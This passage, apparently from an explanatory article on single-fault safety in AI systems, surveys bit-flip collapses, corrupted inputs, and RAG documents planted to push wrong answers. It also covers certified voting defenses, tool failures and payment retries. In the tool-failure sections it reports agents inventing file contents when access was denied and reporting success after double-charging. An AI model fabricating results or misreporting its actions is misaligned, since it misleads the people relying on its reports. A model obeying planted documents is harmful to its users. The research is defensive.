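If a fault adds 1 to the first weight, the result is wrong by 6 in the original version and by 4.24 in the mixed one. Repeating the mixing over 1,024 entries reduces the large activation's share in each to 6/32, or about 0.19, which is no more than its neighbours had. Mathematicians call this mixing a rotation because it preserves the list's length as a vector. Engineers rotate the weights in advance, so only the activations need mixing while the model runs. Rotation limits what each original activation contributes to an entry, but several contributions can still add up in the same entry.

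On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the rotation slowed prompt reading by 5 to 14 percent and token generation by 0.5 to 10 percent, depending on the model. It increased storage by less than 0.6 percent.

In 1,000 random trials on each of four models, no rotated model collapsed. This is strong evidence of an improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, whose unprotected version collapsed in 34 trials. Without protection, two of the other models collapsed only once and the third only twice, so the absence of collapses is weak evidence for them, though their worst perplexities were also far lower with rotation. Liu and Chen warn that observing no collapses does not guarantee zero risk.

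In another test, deliberately chosen bit flips accumulated. The eight unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after between 2 and 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M exceeded that limit at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six were still below it after 100 flips. Reproducing the three known single-bit faults in rotated models took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. Those faults are therefore no longer single points of failure, but this doesn't rule out others.

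The rotation also leaves some stored numbers unprotected, including the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input), the learned weights used in normalization, and the scale factors that convert stored integers back into weight values. Each scale factor applies to a whole group of weights, so a single fault in one makes every weight in its group wrong.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their work among many experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for super weights in four such models. Only one, Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE, lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel set the suspected weights to zero. Wesel suggests that its training allowed the experts to specialize more, but did not test this explanation. Wesel also says that removing one weight can cause this failure, but the reported experiment removed three, each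 in a different expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had already identified the same three experts as critical, and found that the critical experts stayed the same in versions of the model with different later training. The other three models Wesel tested still had abnormally large activations, but Wesel could not find their source.

*SANAI* (2026) repairs flipped bits instead of reducing their effect. It embeds an error-correcting code in the weights themselves, without using extra memory. Because ordinary ECC memory can often correct a single flip, Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight of Phi. Average accuracy over 13 tasks was 64.0 percent with one flip and 61.9 percent with two.

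### Which models fail the strict requirement

The table separates the single faults from the groups. The experiments used different texts and settings, so the perplexities are comparable only within a row.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Perplexity before and after | Single fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | One weight set to zero | 5.67 → 1,211 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | One weight set to zero | 8.08 → infinite | Yes |
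| OPT-125M | One bit | 25.17 → 2,480 | Yes |
| Llama-2-7B | One bit | 5.18 → 21,800 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One bit | 6.13 → 428,000 | Yes |
| OLMo-1B | Two weights set to zero | 13.09 → 47,951 | No |
| Phi-3-mini | Six weights set to zero | 9.48 → 3,543 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Three neurons masked | 10.23 → 22,400 | No |

At least eleven models, including those that Guo and colleagues tested in bfloat16, have been shown to fail after a single fault. The largest has 14 billion parameters.

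A ruined model is a counterexample only if its output counts as hazardous. Many of these collapses are easy to notice because the model repeats one word or prints strings of symbols. A simple check could then stop the system, if stopping is safe. Other damage is harder to spot. Asked to split 20 dollars equally between a boy and his three siblings, one model that Datta and colleagues had damaged answered in fluent sentences but left the boy out and divided the money by three.

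Multiple-choice scores can hide even an obvious collapse. When Subramanian and colleagues set two weights of OLMo-7B to zero, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its score on a science quiz fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The quiz counts whichever of four answers the model gives the highest probability as its choice, and a model can often still rank four answers when it can no longer write one.

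Failing to find a counterexample in a model does not show that none exists. The guided search in *Rotated Robustness* needed at least two flips for every unprotected model, including the three in which one flip is enough. The random trials also leave bits untested, since at a rate of 3 flips per 10,000 bits, about three quarters of a model's bits never flip in 1,000 trials. About 90,000 trials would probably flip every bit of Qwen2.5-7B at least once, but always along with about 15 million others. The test would still measure only average perplexity on one set of texts, so a flip that changed only the answer to one question about a drug dose would go unnoticed. Only a proof could rule out such a flip, and language models are still far too large for that kind of proof.

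## One corrupted input

Faults can also reach a model through its input, much of which comes from things the model's maker doesn't control, such as cameras, sensors and websites. An input fault changes one unit of the input to any other value it could take and leaves the rest unchanged. The unit might be a pixel, a patch of an image, a sensor reading, a character, a word or a document. As with the cracked lens described earlier, this is a fault only if the system S includes whatever supplied the unit.

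### The choice of unit

A system can survive the loss of a unit only if the rest of the input still determines a safe answer. Suppose the pump's dosing network reads a single blood pressure sensor, which sticks at a low value. The network receives the same input as it would from a patient whose pressure really is low, so no training could teach it to tell the two apart. With three sensors, the pump could use the middle reading. If two sensors show 62 and 64, the middle reading stays between those values whatever the third shows.

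Deleting a "the" from a medical record changes nothing, but deleting the "not" from "do not give penicillin" reverses the instruction. No model can detect that deletion unless the record mentions a penicillin allergy somewhere else. So for some prompts, no model can stay right after every possible one-word change.

The strength of a guarantee against one corrupted image patch depends on the patch's size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) gives guarantees for programs that name several objects in one picture. These are fairly strong for patches covering up to 2 percent of the image, weaker from 8 percent, and close to zero at 32 percent.

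### Chance faults and chosen ones

The strict definition covers every value the unit can take, whether dust on a lens or a hostile person produced it. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) looked for single pixels that could change how a network classified a handwritten digit. It found one such pixel in an image of a 2 and 47 in an image of a 7, out of 784 pixels in each, so both images fail the strict test. The cause does matter for a probability claim. If a random pixel fails, the chance that it is one of these is 1 in 784 for the 2 and about 1 in 17 for the 7, and the pixel would still have to take a harmful value.

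The best-known result of this kind comes from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), in which a search program chose the position and colour of one pixel in photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. In tests of three networks on 500 images each, the program found a pixel that changed the network's answer for between 64 and 73 percent of the images. Those images came from a version of the test set that already contained blurring, rotation and some bad pixels. On the original images, with a more limited search, the figures were 23 to 35 percent. On larger photographs, changing one pixel fooled an older network, AlexNet, for 16 percent of the images.

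These figures are lower limits, because a 32 × 32 colour image allows about 17 billion single-pixel changes and the program tried at most about 364,000 per image.

### One sensor

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a system to locate objects around a car, randomly leaving out a sensor during training, and then tested it after the complete loss of either sensor. Without cameras, the system kept 85.2 percent of its average precision, a standard score for finding objects in the right places. Without LiDAR, it kept 67.3 percent. The paper concludes that the system preserves essential safety margins, but an average score can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether the missed objects are distant parked cars or nearby pedestrians.

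How a system is trained affects how well it works when a sensor fails. Grace-BEV, described in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), first learned to work from cameras alone and then to combine cameras with LiDAR. Skipping the first stage severely weakened its performance without LiDAR.

A dead sensor is also the easy case, because the system can tell that no data is arriving. A sensor that sends plausible but wrong data is harder to handle. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes systems that do worse when they combine a good sensor with a corrupted one than with the good sensor alone. Such corruption can lower leading systems' scores on a measure of scene understanding by 5 to 16 points. The paper's own method, which estimates how much to trust each sensor, lost 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for an existing system.

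Two sensors may also fail together. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected faults into driving systems and found that one sensor could often make up for missing data from the other. But strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the LiDAR at the same time, and safety violations became much more frequent. A fault list that covers only one sensor failing at a time would omit this case, where both failures have a common cause.

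### One character or word

Prompts often include a few worked examples, separated by a character such as a comma or hash sign. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 different separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". A Llama model almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B was no less sensitive than the smaller one.

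These models are now old, and the test compares extremes, whereas GPT-4o averaged 69.3 percent over all 30 characters. The separator also appears between every pair of examples, so changing it alters several positions at once. This still counts as one fault if a single program setting supplies the character, just as one stored weight counts once however many connections use it. Naming the separator in the prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 14 points.

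Small edits to the question itself have milder effects on average. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compared answers to French questions before and after light or heavier edits, some of which changed more than one character or word. With the heavier edits, Gemma-3-4B changed 11.5 percent of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because the edits spoiled 5.30 percent of the answers and corrected 3.96 percent. The other changed answers went from one wrong choice to another. Bit flips can also produce gains that partly offset the losses. Under a single-fault requirement, only the spoiled answers count.

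*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to a strict one-word fault. The experiment erased a small Qwen model's stored results for one word of a maths problem, and the model had to answer without them. The method picked words that seemed to contribute nothing, yet the erasure changed 23.0 percent of the final answers. It corrected 13.5 percent of all answers, so it turned at most 9.5 percent from right to wrong.

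### One document among several

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use facts it never learned in training, but it also depends on whoever wrote the documents.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, gave models ten search results per question and replaced one with text instructing the model to give a particular wrong answer. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77 to 49 percent when the bad document came first and to 64 percent when it came last. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, did worse when the bad document came last, with accuracy falling from 64 to 12 percent. A list of possible document faults therefore has to include where the bad document appears.

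Ordinary mistakes do harm too. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used simple rules to alter passages by swapping a place name, changing a number or inserting a "never". A Llama model received three passages per question, with instructions to answer only from them. When one passage was altered, the model lost 35.7 percent of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 0.4 percent when none were. The study used only 37 distinct questions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 25 and 48 percent. The losses also include refusals to answer. Only 10.8 percent of the answers repeated the false detail, so the harm was smaller if H contains only false statements.

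The rule for changing numbers often had no number to change, so Fasolino counted only the alterations that took place. In an earlier version of the study, a rounding rule altered one passage even in the runs meant to be clean.

Agents that search the web repeatedly can check one page against another. *SafeSearch* (2025) added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 test cases and found that reminding agents to be careful gave limited protection. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the added site misled agents in up to 90.5 percent of cases. It also cites evidence that agents which keep searching often dilute the effect of a single bad page, unless a bad entry appears in the results of every search. One altered page can do this if it ranks highly for many searches, and it still counts as a single fault. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated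 Content* (2026) found that agents cited text added to a single page in 38 to 51 percent of their reports on a topic.

### How a vote gives a guarantee

No experiment can try every possible false document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by limiting what any one document can affect. Its system, RobustRAG, runs the model on the same question several times, each time with a different document, and combines the answers.

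Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question separately from each of ten documents, and the most common answer wins. It answers A from six documents, B from three and C from one. A corrupted document can change only the answer based on that document. At worst, it changes one A to a B, and A still wins 5 to 4. The final answer is therefore the same whichever document is corrupted and whatever it contains.

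One changed vote can reduce the lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. A lead of three is therefore always enough to protect the answer from one corrupted document. If the lead is two, such as 5 to 3, one corrupted document can produce a tie, and the outcome then depends on how the system breaks ties. If the lead is one, it can reverse the result. The answer is safe from k corrupted documents if the lead is greater than 2k.

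Free text is harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords, at most once per answer, and have the model write a final answer from the keywords that occur often enough. Suppose a keyword needs three mentions and nine of the ten documents are sound. A keyword with at least three mentions among the nine always stays, and one with fewer than two never does, because the bad document can add only one mention. A keyword with exactly two stays only if the bad document adds a third. A checking program tries every combination of these borderline keywords and certifies the question only if every resulting final answer is right.

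A second version runs the model on each document separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one document has limited influence on the total, just as clipping limits the influence of a Byzantine neuron.

The idea appeared earlier in image recognition. In randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each showing only a few random pixels, and the most common label becomes the final answer. If each copy shows 5 percent of the pixels, a faulty pixel appears in about 5 percent of the copies and can't overturn a lead of more than 10 percentage points. PatchGuard instead has the network process small regions of the image separately, so a corrupted patch can affect only the few regions it touches.

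A later method, PatchCleanser, hides parts of the image and does not rely on a simple vote. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes its two rounds of masking. The masks are placed so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer for the image without the patch under every pair of masks. When the patch is added, the classifier is still right if one mask covers it, whatever second mask is used. With a mask that leaves the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong answer in the first round, but adding the covering mask in the second round corrects it, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong answer.

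### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases in which the answer is right and provably stays right under every fault on the list. Clean accuracy is accuracy with no fault present. According to Xiang and colleagues, popular certified image classifiers such as PatchGuard can lose 10 to 20 percent or more of their clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Newer methods lose less clean accuracy.

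| Task and method | Fault | Clean accuracy lost | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser | Patch of 2% of the image | Little | 62.1% |
| Traffic signs, PatchCleanser with special training, two networks | Patch of 2.4% | 0.6 and 2.4 points | 53.5% and 60.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama 2, voting | One document in ten | 1 point | 69% |
| Short answers on recent news, Mistral, keywords | One document in ten | None (2 points gained) | 38% |
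| Short answers to search questions, Llama 2, token probabilities | One document in ten | 4 points | 36% |

The traffic sign figures come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). With ordinary training, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7 and 4.8 percent of the signs, because the networks had not been trained on signs with parts hidden. Training them on masked images accounted for most of the improvement. The check runs the network 666 times per image, once for each of the 36 mask positions and once for each of the 630 pairs of positions.

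On the news questions, Mistral was right 71 percent of the time with no fault, but only 38 percent of the answers had a guarantee. The relative version of single-fault safety would require these two figures to be equal. Mistral could still get the other answers right with a bad document, and accuracy stayed at 72 percent when Xiang and colleagues tried two known kinds. For about a third of the questions, the evidence is a test result rather than a proof.

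Shen and colleagues measured a larger drop in performance with the keyword method. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered clean accuracy on news questions from 77 to 71 percent and the quality score for short biographies from 81 to 61. Their own method finds the largest group of documents whose separate answers don't contradict one another and gives that whole group to the model. It scored 76 percent on the news questions with no documents corrupted, 70 with the first document corrupted and 76 with the last.

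The guarantee behind this improvement is weaker because it depends on a second model that detects contradictions. With nine sound documents out of ten, the theorem holds only if this detector reports a false contradiction in fewer than 1 in 18 pairs. The detector is wrong on about 9 percent of ordinary test items, though not all of those mistakes are false contradictions. The theorem also applies only when the number of documents is "large enough", so for ten documents only experiments support the improvement.

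Other successors make similar trade-offs. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every bad document if good and bad documents lie far enough apart in a model's internal representation. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far bad documents can shift a numerical summary of the retrieved text, but even a small shift could change the answer.

### Stable but wrong, and questions that need several parts

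A vote shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If eight of ten web pages copy an outdated dose from the same leaflet, that dose wins the vote 8 to 2, and no single corrupted page can change the result. Researchers can leave such cases out of certified accuracy because they know the right answers, but a hospital using the system would not know them.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026) show in *RAGStress* how much harm a shared error can do. They corrupted every document a model received, imitating ordinary damage to a document collection, such as outdated facts. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.6 percent with correct documents, 42.3 percent with none and 27 percent with false ones. If one faulty database update corrupted all the documents, that would count as a single fault, and voting would not protect against it.

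Splitting the input also fails when the answer depends on several parts together. Suppose one document gives a patient's weight and another gives the dose per kilogram. Neither is enough to work out the dose, so the model can only reply "I don't know" to each. Shen and colleagues' method doesn't solve this, because it discards documents that produce that reply before it forms the group. The same problem occurs with images, where a mask over the first digit of a speed limit sign makes 30 and 80 look the same. Many realistic research tasks require combining information in this way, and *The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds its test questions so that no single document contains the complete answer.

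Larger groups help with this but weaken the guarantee. Putting three documents in each group eliminated a 7-point loss of clean accuracy in one version of Xiang and colleagues' system, but lowered its certified accuracy. Ten documents make only four such groups, so a lead of three in a simple vote requires all four to agree, or three to agree and the fourth to abstain.

They suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each. The answer to one question often determines what to search for next, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an error at one stage can affect later ones. Each stage would need its own guarantee, and a document used at several stages could corrupt one vote in each.

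The guarantee also assumes that everything except the input works. The same model gives all ten answers, so one wrong weight can change all ten votes.

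## One failing tool or lost message

A false document can mislead a model, but a tool call can also change something outside the model, such as a bank balance or a flight booking. A fault in the call may therefore leave the agent with wrong information, an unfinished action, or a finished action it has no confirmation of.

### Five ways a call can go wrong

Suppose a hospital agent asks a database for a patient's weight in order to work out a dose. The correct reply is 64 kilograms.

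| Fault | What the agent receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Access denied" | The message itself |
| Delay | 64, after half a minute | A clock |
| No reply | Nothing | A time limit |
| Malformed result | A list of names instead of a number | A format check |
| Plausible wrong result | 46 | A second source |

Each of these faults can be transient, intermittent or permanent, and the right response depends on which. Retrying usually fixes a transient fault but won't fix a permanent one. An intermittent fault can disappear during a test call and return on the next real call.

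A simple program can detect the first four faults without understanding the task. The 46 is harder to detect because it arrives on time, has the right format and is a normal weight for an adult. As with the pump's stuck blood pressure sensor, the agent receives the same thing it would receive if the value were true. Asking again doesn't help if the database holds the wrong number. The agent needs an independent record and a reason to look for one when nothing seems wrong.

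### Faults drawn from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents with MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and delays, blocks or alters the tools' replies. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) The program injected faults in the proportions the team had found in its survey of discussion threads: about 71 percent explicit errors, 15 percent wrong results in a valid format, 10 percent delays or missing replies, and 4 percent malformed results.

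The experiment's 1,350 runs combined 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's loop). Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector idle and three times with faults. A language model graded the results. The average score for completing the task was 8.08 out of 10 with the injector idle and 3.23 with faults. Losses ranged from 19 percent for unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, to 97 percent for a task that needed live data on popular games.

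The two models were the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished 91.1 percent of its runs, compared with 95.6 percent for the smaller. The uncertainty is wide enough that either model could have a modest advantage, and the comparison covers only one model family.

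The framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost about 4.3 points, while those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK or with the benchmark's own planning loop lost about 5.1 and 5.2. These differences are close to what chance could produce, but agents in different frameworks clearly behaved differently after a fault. Agents in the planning loop tried another tool after 68 percent of failed calls, whereas agents in the other two most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. In the reasoning records that Iannillo and colleagues examined, all from the larger model in the planning loop, the agent never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary.

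This stress test did not inject exactly one fault per run. Permanent faults, which people over-report, made up 91 percent of the fault mix, and once the injector drew one, it applied it to every later call to every tool. The 395 runs with any faults had 1,905 in total, or almost five each. If the unit of failure is the whole tool server, a permanent fault counts as one fault. But the result doesn't show what happens when a single call or a single tool fails.

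It also provides little evidence about errors that are hard to notice, such as one wrong weight in an otherwise correct record. To produce an incorrect result, the injector replaced about a third of the words in a reply with random values of the same type, which is much easier to notice. Even so, agents kept going for longer with these replies, making 7.5 faulty calls per run on average, compared with 4.2 when they received explicit errors.

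### Brief faults and badly placed error messages

Short faults do much less damage. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks, with faults in roughly 15 to 20 percent of tool calls. Out of 80 runs per condition, agents failed one when the only faults were timeouts, two with partial replies, five when a service refused requests because too many had arrived, and three with a mixture of faults. These failures are too few to rank the faults.

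Gupta also compared two agent designs. ReAct, the simpler one, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step of written self-criticism after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52. Chance could explain that difference too, and the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are now old. The timeouts were also easy to handle, because a call that timed out in Gupta's simulator never reached the tool, so the agent could always retry safely.

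Many agents don't retry even when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, where agent software normally puts it, five of the first six models tested repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Those five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors when the error appeared in a note in the user's message instead.

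How the software recorded the failure also mattered. After an error that no retry could fix, such as denied access, Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped and told the user 95 percent of the time. The rate fell to 2 percent when the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a note to an earlier message. The rate rose to 100 percent when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message.

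Woo and colleagues built the better version into the software that runs the model. This raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a public test of tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a test that also includes silently corrupted results. The software must infer the kind of error from its wording. It gave correct advice for about 30 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 4 percent and none for the rest. Agents scored another 17 to 19 points higher when a program identified the exact kind of fault for them.

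### Lost quality and harm

An agent can score low under faults without doing anything dangerous. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent scored zero on every measure after reporting that it couldn't use the map search and offering to try another approach. Another agent, asked to convert units with a tool, did the conversions from memory instead and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Its answers were apparently good, but the same habit would be dangerous if an agent were converting a patient's weight.

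For single-fault safety, the first agent's behaviour is usually acceptable, because missing a goal isn't hazardous in itself. Inventing a result is hazardous whenever somebody might act on it. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 combines both kinds of outcome, so it isn't an estimate of how often one fault causes harm.

Woo and colleagues measured the difference directly, though on a small scale. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file, but the service refused access. With ordinary error messages, the agent wrote a file anyway in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. Since it had no data, it must have invented the contents. With the added note, it reported the problem and wrote no file in all 12 runs. A task score would record a failure whether or not the agent wrote a file, but only the invented files could mislead someone.

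### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and the messages between them can go missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected 15,882 faults into such systems on 100 tasks, and 80.2 percent of the affected runs failed. In the basic arrangement, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to a final decision-maker.

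Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. As with tools, a faulty message is more dangerous when it still looks valid. The silent share was 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing and 26.3 percent when its content was altered. It was zero when the worker's evidence never arrived, because the next agent could not proceed normally.

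Zhou and colleagues counted one run as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The 80.2 percent therefore includes broken procedures as well as wrong answers.

Adding a direct line from the worker to the decision-maker raised the success rate under faults from 3.3 to 53.0 percent. A third arrangement, with a supervisor in place of the planner, verifier and decision-maker, succeeded in 3.2 percent of runs. The benefit of the extra line depended on where the fault occurred. The line raised success by about 66 percentage points when the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, but by less than one point when the fault came earlier, because both lines then carried the effects of the same fault. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence, so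 the 53.0 percent partly reflects the choice of faults. On a mixed set of faults, adding the line fixed 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5 percent.

A second line of defense can also keep an error hidden until that line fails too. In a follow-up test of the version with the second line, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2 percent of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

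Asking for the evidence again worked only if the fault had passed. In the basic arrangement, checking the evidence and requesting it again rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first message, but none of 18 when it also hit the replacement.

### When a fault test counts as evidence

An agent that trusts a false tool result may have ignored a warning or never had one. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a test must establish to distinguish these cases. In one fault from the paper, an airline's booking tool replies "status: success" but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation.

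He and colleagues used a test case only if the agent could have found the contradicting record through its ordinary tools before relying on the false result. The record also had to come from a source that the fault had not altered. They ran the faulty version only with agents that had solved the same task without a fault. They also checked whether each fault took effect, and it did in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

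In the main analysis, agents relied on the false booking message in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of the 101, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27, it saw the reservation only after first using the false result, for example by telling the customer that the flight was changed. Only the remaining 17 runs show an agent relying on the message despite having seen evidence against it.

All 101 count against single-fault safety if a false confirmation is hazardous, because the requirement concerns what the system does, regardless of why. The remedy depends on whether the agent looked up the record. An agent that never looks needs a compulsory check after each booking, while one that looks and disregards the record needs a better model or a program that blocks the confirmation. Whether an agent looks depends partly on prompting. In a paired test, removing a cue to look up the reservation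 cut the number of runs with a lookup from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the agent relied on the false message in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Discovering an error late doesn't undo the damage it has caused. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the consequences. A customer who has already left for the airport still needs the consequences repaired after the agent revises its belief.

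### A payment that times out

An agent has to charge a customer 50 dollars for invoice 1047. It sends the request and the payment service charges the card, but the network loses the reply. The agent sees only a timeout, which it would also see if the service had never received the request or were still processing the charge.

The table gives the number of charges the customer ends up with, assuming that a retry goes through and that the service's records are up to date.

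| What the agent does after the timeout | Request never arrived | Charged, reply lost | Charge still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks the records, retries if it finds no charge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retries with the original request identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a new identifier | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A request identifier, or idempotency key, is a code that the agent sends with the payment request. If the service receives the same code again, it returns the result of the first charge instead of charging again. The agent has to include the code in the original request, because the service can't match a retry to a request that had none.

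In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on tasks of this kind. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5 percent of runs when the reply was lost, because they checked the records first. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. The rate was 74 percent when the network delivered one request twice, which can charge a customer twice even if the agent never retries.

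Better models can't fully solve the problem of slow requests. Li proves this by comparing a charge request that never arrived with one that is only slow. Until the slow charge appears, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that eventually retries a lost request must therefore also retry a slow one if the delay lasts long enough, and the customer is then charged twice. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few do.

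Offering identifiers for every action cut the share of runs with a repeated action from 28 to 4 percent. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the identifier out of its first request or changed it for the retry. Agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs in which they had repeated an action, so their reports would rarely reveal a double charge.

The model itself has to copy the identifier correctly. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid identifier and an invalid one. It retried with the valid one in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes with either label.

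A language model also writes each request from scratch, so the retry may differ from the original. For example, the first request might describe the charge as "Invoice 1047" and the second as "Payment for invoice 1047". The outcome depends on how the system handles identifiers.

If the model keeps the old identifier, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rule rejects the request because the details have changed. Li's simulated service follows this rule. The customer has paid once, but the agent has received an error message instead of a receipt. If the agent concludes that the payment failed and tries again with a new identifier, the customer pays twice.

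The system could instead compute the identifier from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's name, the type of action, the full content and a time window. The reworded description would then produce a new identifier and a second charge. Even an unchanged retry gets a new identifier if it falls in the next time window.

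*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the identifier from selected fields only. If these are the customer and the invoice number, rewording the request does no harm because the service still returns the first result. But if the model corrects the amount from 50 dollars to 45, the service also returns the first result, and the customer remains charged 50. By default, the service keeps identifiers for only 24 hours, so a retry two days later would go through as a new payment.

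It is safer for an ordinary program to handle retries instead of the model. The program creates one identifier per invoice, saves the exact request before sending it, and resends the saved copy until the service replies. In Li's experiments, a program that attached identifiers to every action raised the share of runs in which each action was done exactly once to 99 percent. This design also makes it less dangerous to give a model general advice to retry. Woo and colleagues give the model a note that repeating a call after a temporary failure should succeed, but they warn against using the note for payments without this kind of protection.

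With the saved request, one lost reply can no longer cause a double charge through that service. But a different service won't recognize the identifier, so an agent that switches to a second payment provider after the timeout can still charge the customer twice. The saved request also doesn't correct a wrong customer or amount, so the program will still make the wrong payment once.

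## One wrong step by an agent

An agent can go wrong even when every tool works, for example by deleting the wrong file or booking the wrong date. A step fault replaces one of the agent's decisions with a wrong one and changes nothing else. The cause could be a flipped bit, a misleading web page or an ordinary misjudgement. The agent can then notice and repair the mistake, so S(f, x) covers the rest of the run, including any repair.

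### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the agent repairs 90 percent of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of finishing without one is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls to about 37 percent. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets the agent take ten times as many steps with about the same reliability.

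In this example, 63 percent of runs contain at least one wrong step and 26 percent contain two or more. Under the Johner Institute's rule for likely faults, the agent would therefore have to stay safe when a wrong step is combined with another fault.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the assumption that every part of a long output is equally risky. They argue that a language model's errors matter mostly at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. If k of n tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is roughly

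(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate elsewhere. They expect k to grow more slowly than n and perhaps to stop growing altogether.

For agents, this changes the forecast for long tasks but barely changes it for short ones. Suppose the 100-step agent can go wrong only at five decisive steps, each with a 20 percent chance of error. The average error rate is still 1 percent per step, and the chance of a perfect run is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, slightly lower than with evenly spread errors. If a 1,000-step task also has only five decisive steps, the chance stays at 33 percent. With errors spread evenly at 1 percent per step, it would be about 1 in 23,000.

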